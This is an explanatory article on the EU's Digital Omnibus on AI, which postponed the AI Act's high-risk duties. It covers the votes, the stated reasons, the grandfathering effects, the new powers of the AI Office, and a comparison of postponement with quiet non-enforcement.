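On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament replaced this conditional start with fixed dates to give companies "predictability and legal certainty", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

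Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The final text passed in June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). It took effect on July 27, six days before the duties for hiring, lending and similar uses would have begun.

The omnibus gives three official reasons for the delay:

- **Missing standards.** A company that follows an official technical standard counts as complying with the matching duty. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these in 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one that August. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, after the duties were originally due to start.
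- **Missing authorities.** National regulators enforce most of the high-risk rules. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point, according to 高, though the deadline had been August 2025.
- **Cost.** Without standards or regulators, companies would have spent much more on working out what to do.

Politics also played a part. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The US government had been attacking European technology rules for most of that year, and American technology companies lobbied against the Act. The omnibus does not mention foreign pressure, and it is hard to say how much it mattered. Some delay was likely anyway because the standards were late. But the EU's institutions and governments, which cited the late standards as a reason for the delay, were partly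 responsible for that lateness.

Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, calls the omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that they gave Brussels more time but left the excessive duties in place. Digital rights groups had the opposite complaint about the Commission's wider package of changes to digital law, which they saw as a retreat from protecting people.

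The 16-month delay also has a permanent effect, because a high-risk system that goes on sale before the duties start does not have to meet them unless its maker significantly changes its design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell it for years without meeting the high-risk duties, while a competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 would have to comply from the first day. This exemption may also discourage makers from improving a tool, because a big enough improvement would end it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

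Besides postponing duties, the omnibus bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, starting December 2, 2026. It also lets more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

It also strengthens the AI Office, which will supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those embedded in the largest online platforms. The office can inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties. It must publish its decisions on binding promises, breaches and fines. When a national regulator asks it to act, it is supposed to reply within four months that it will, or explain why it won't. Under *Heckler*, an American agency usually owes nobody such an explanation.

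The time limit for fining a company that breaks the Act is five years. Under draft rules, each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### Postponing in public and quietly not enforcing

The EU could have kept the original dates and asked regulators to be lenient with companies. New York City did something close to this with its hiring law.

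| | Postponement by amendment | Quiet non-enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Published text, dates and reasons | Outsiders have to infer it from the lack of cases |
| Equal treatment | Same dates for everyone, but older products keep an exemption | Depends on whom officials choose to pursue |
| Certainty for firms | No duty until the new date | Duty still applies, and officials can enforce it later |
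| Chance to object | Consultation, debate and recorded votes | Little or none |

Postponement is clearly more open than non-enforcement and gives critics more chance to object, since non-enforcement leaves them nothing to amend or vote on. The omnibus went to Parliament, the Council and two advisory committees, and Parliament changed the text significantly.

Its advantage in certainty was smaller than the table suggests. For eight months after the Commission's proposal, companies did not know whether the August 2026 date would hold. Cautious companies had to keep spending on preparation, while those that gambled on a delay saved that money. The uncertainty unfairly rewarded the companies that gambled, an effect that does not appear in any legal text.

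Postponement is also worse than neglected enforcement in one way for the people the law protects. New officials can start enforcing a neglected duty, as in New York, but a duty postponed by amendment does not apply until its new date, and bringing that date forward would take another law. A job applicant rejected in early 2027 can still use Europe's older laws on discrimination and data protection, but the Act's duties on hiring tools will not yet apply.

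The leniency for code signatories falls between enforcement discretion and formal rulemaking. The Commission published its terms, and any model maker could sign the code, but neither Parliament nor the public voted on the terms. The British FCA also takes a middle course by relying on existing duties, so there is no new deadline to postpone.

Whether the new dates hold depends on the same institutions that missed the old ones. Under the omnibus, the Commission is to have guidance and other support ready in good time. In November 2026 it was consulting on a template that some users of high-risk systems will need for assessing effects on people's rights, but most of the technical standards were still unfinished a year before the first new deadline. If the standards are late again, companies that put off preparing can point out that those who waited last time benefited.
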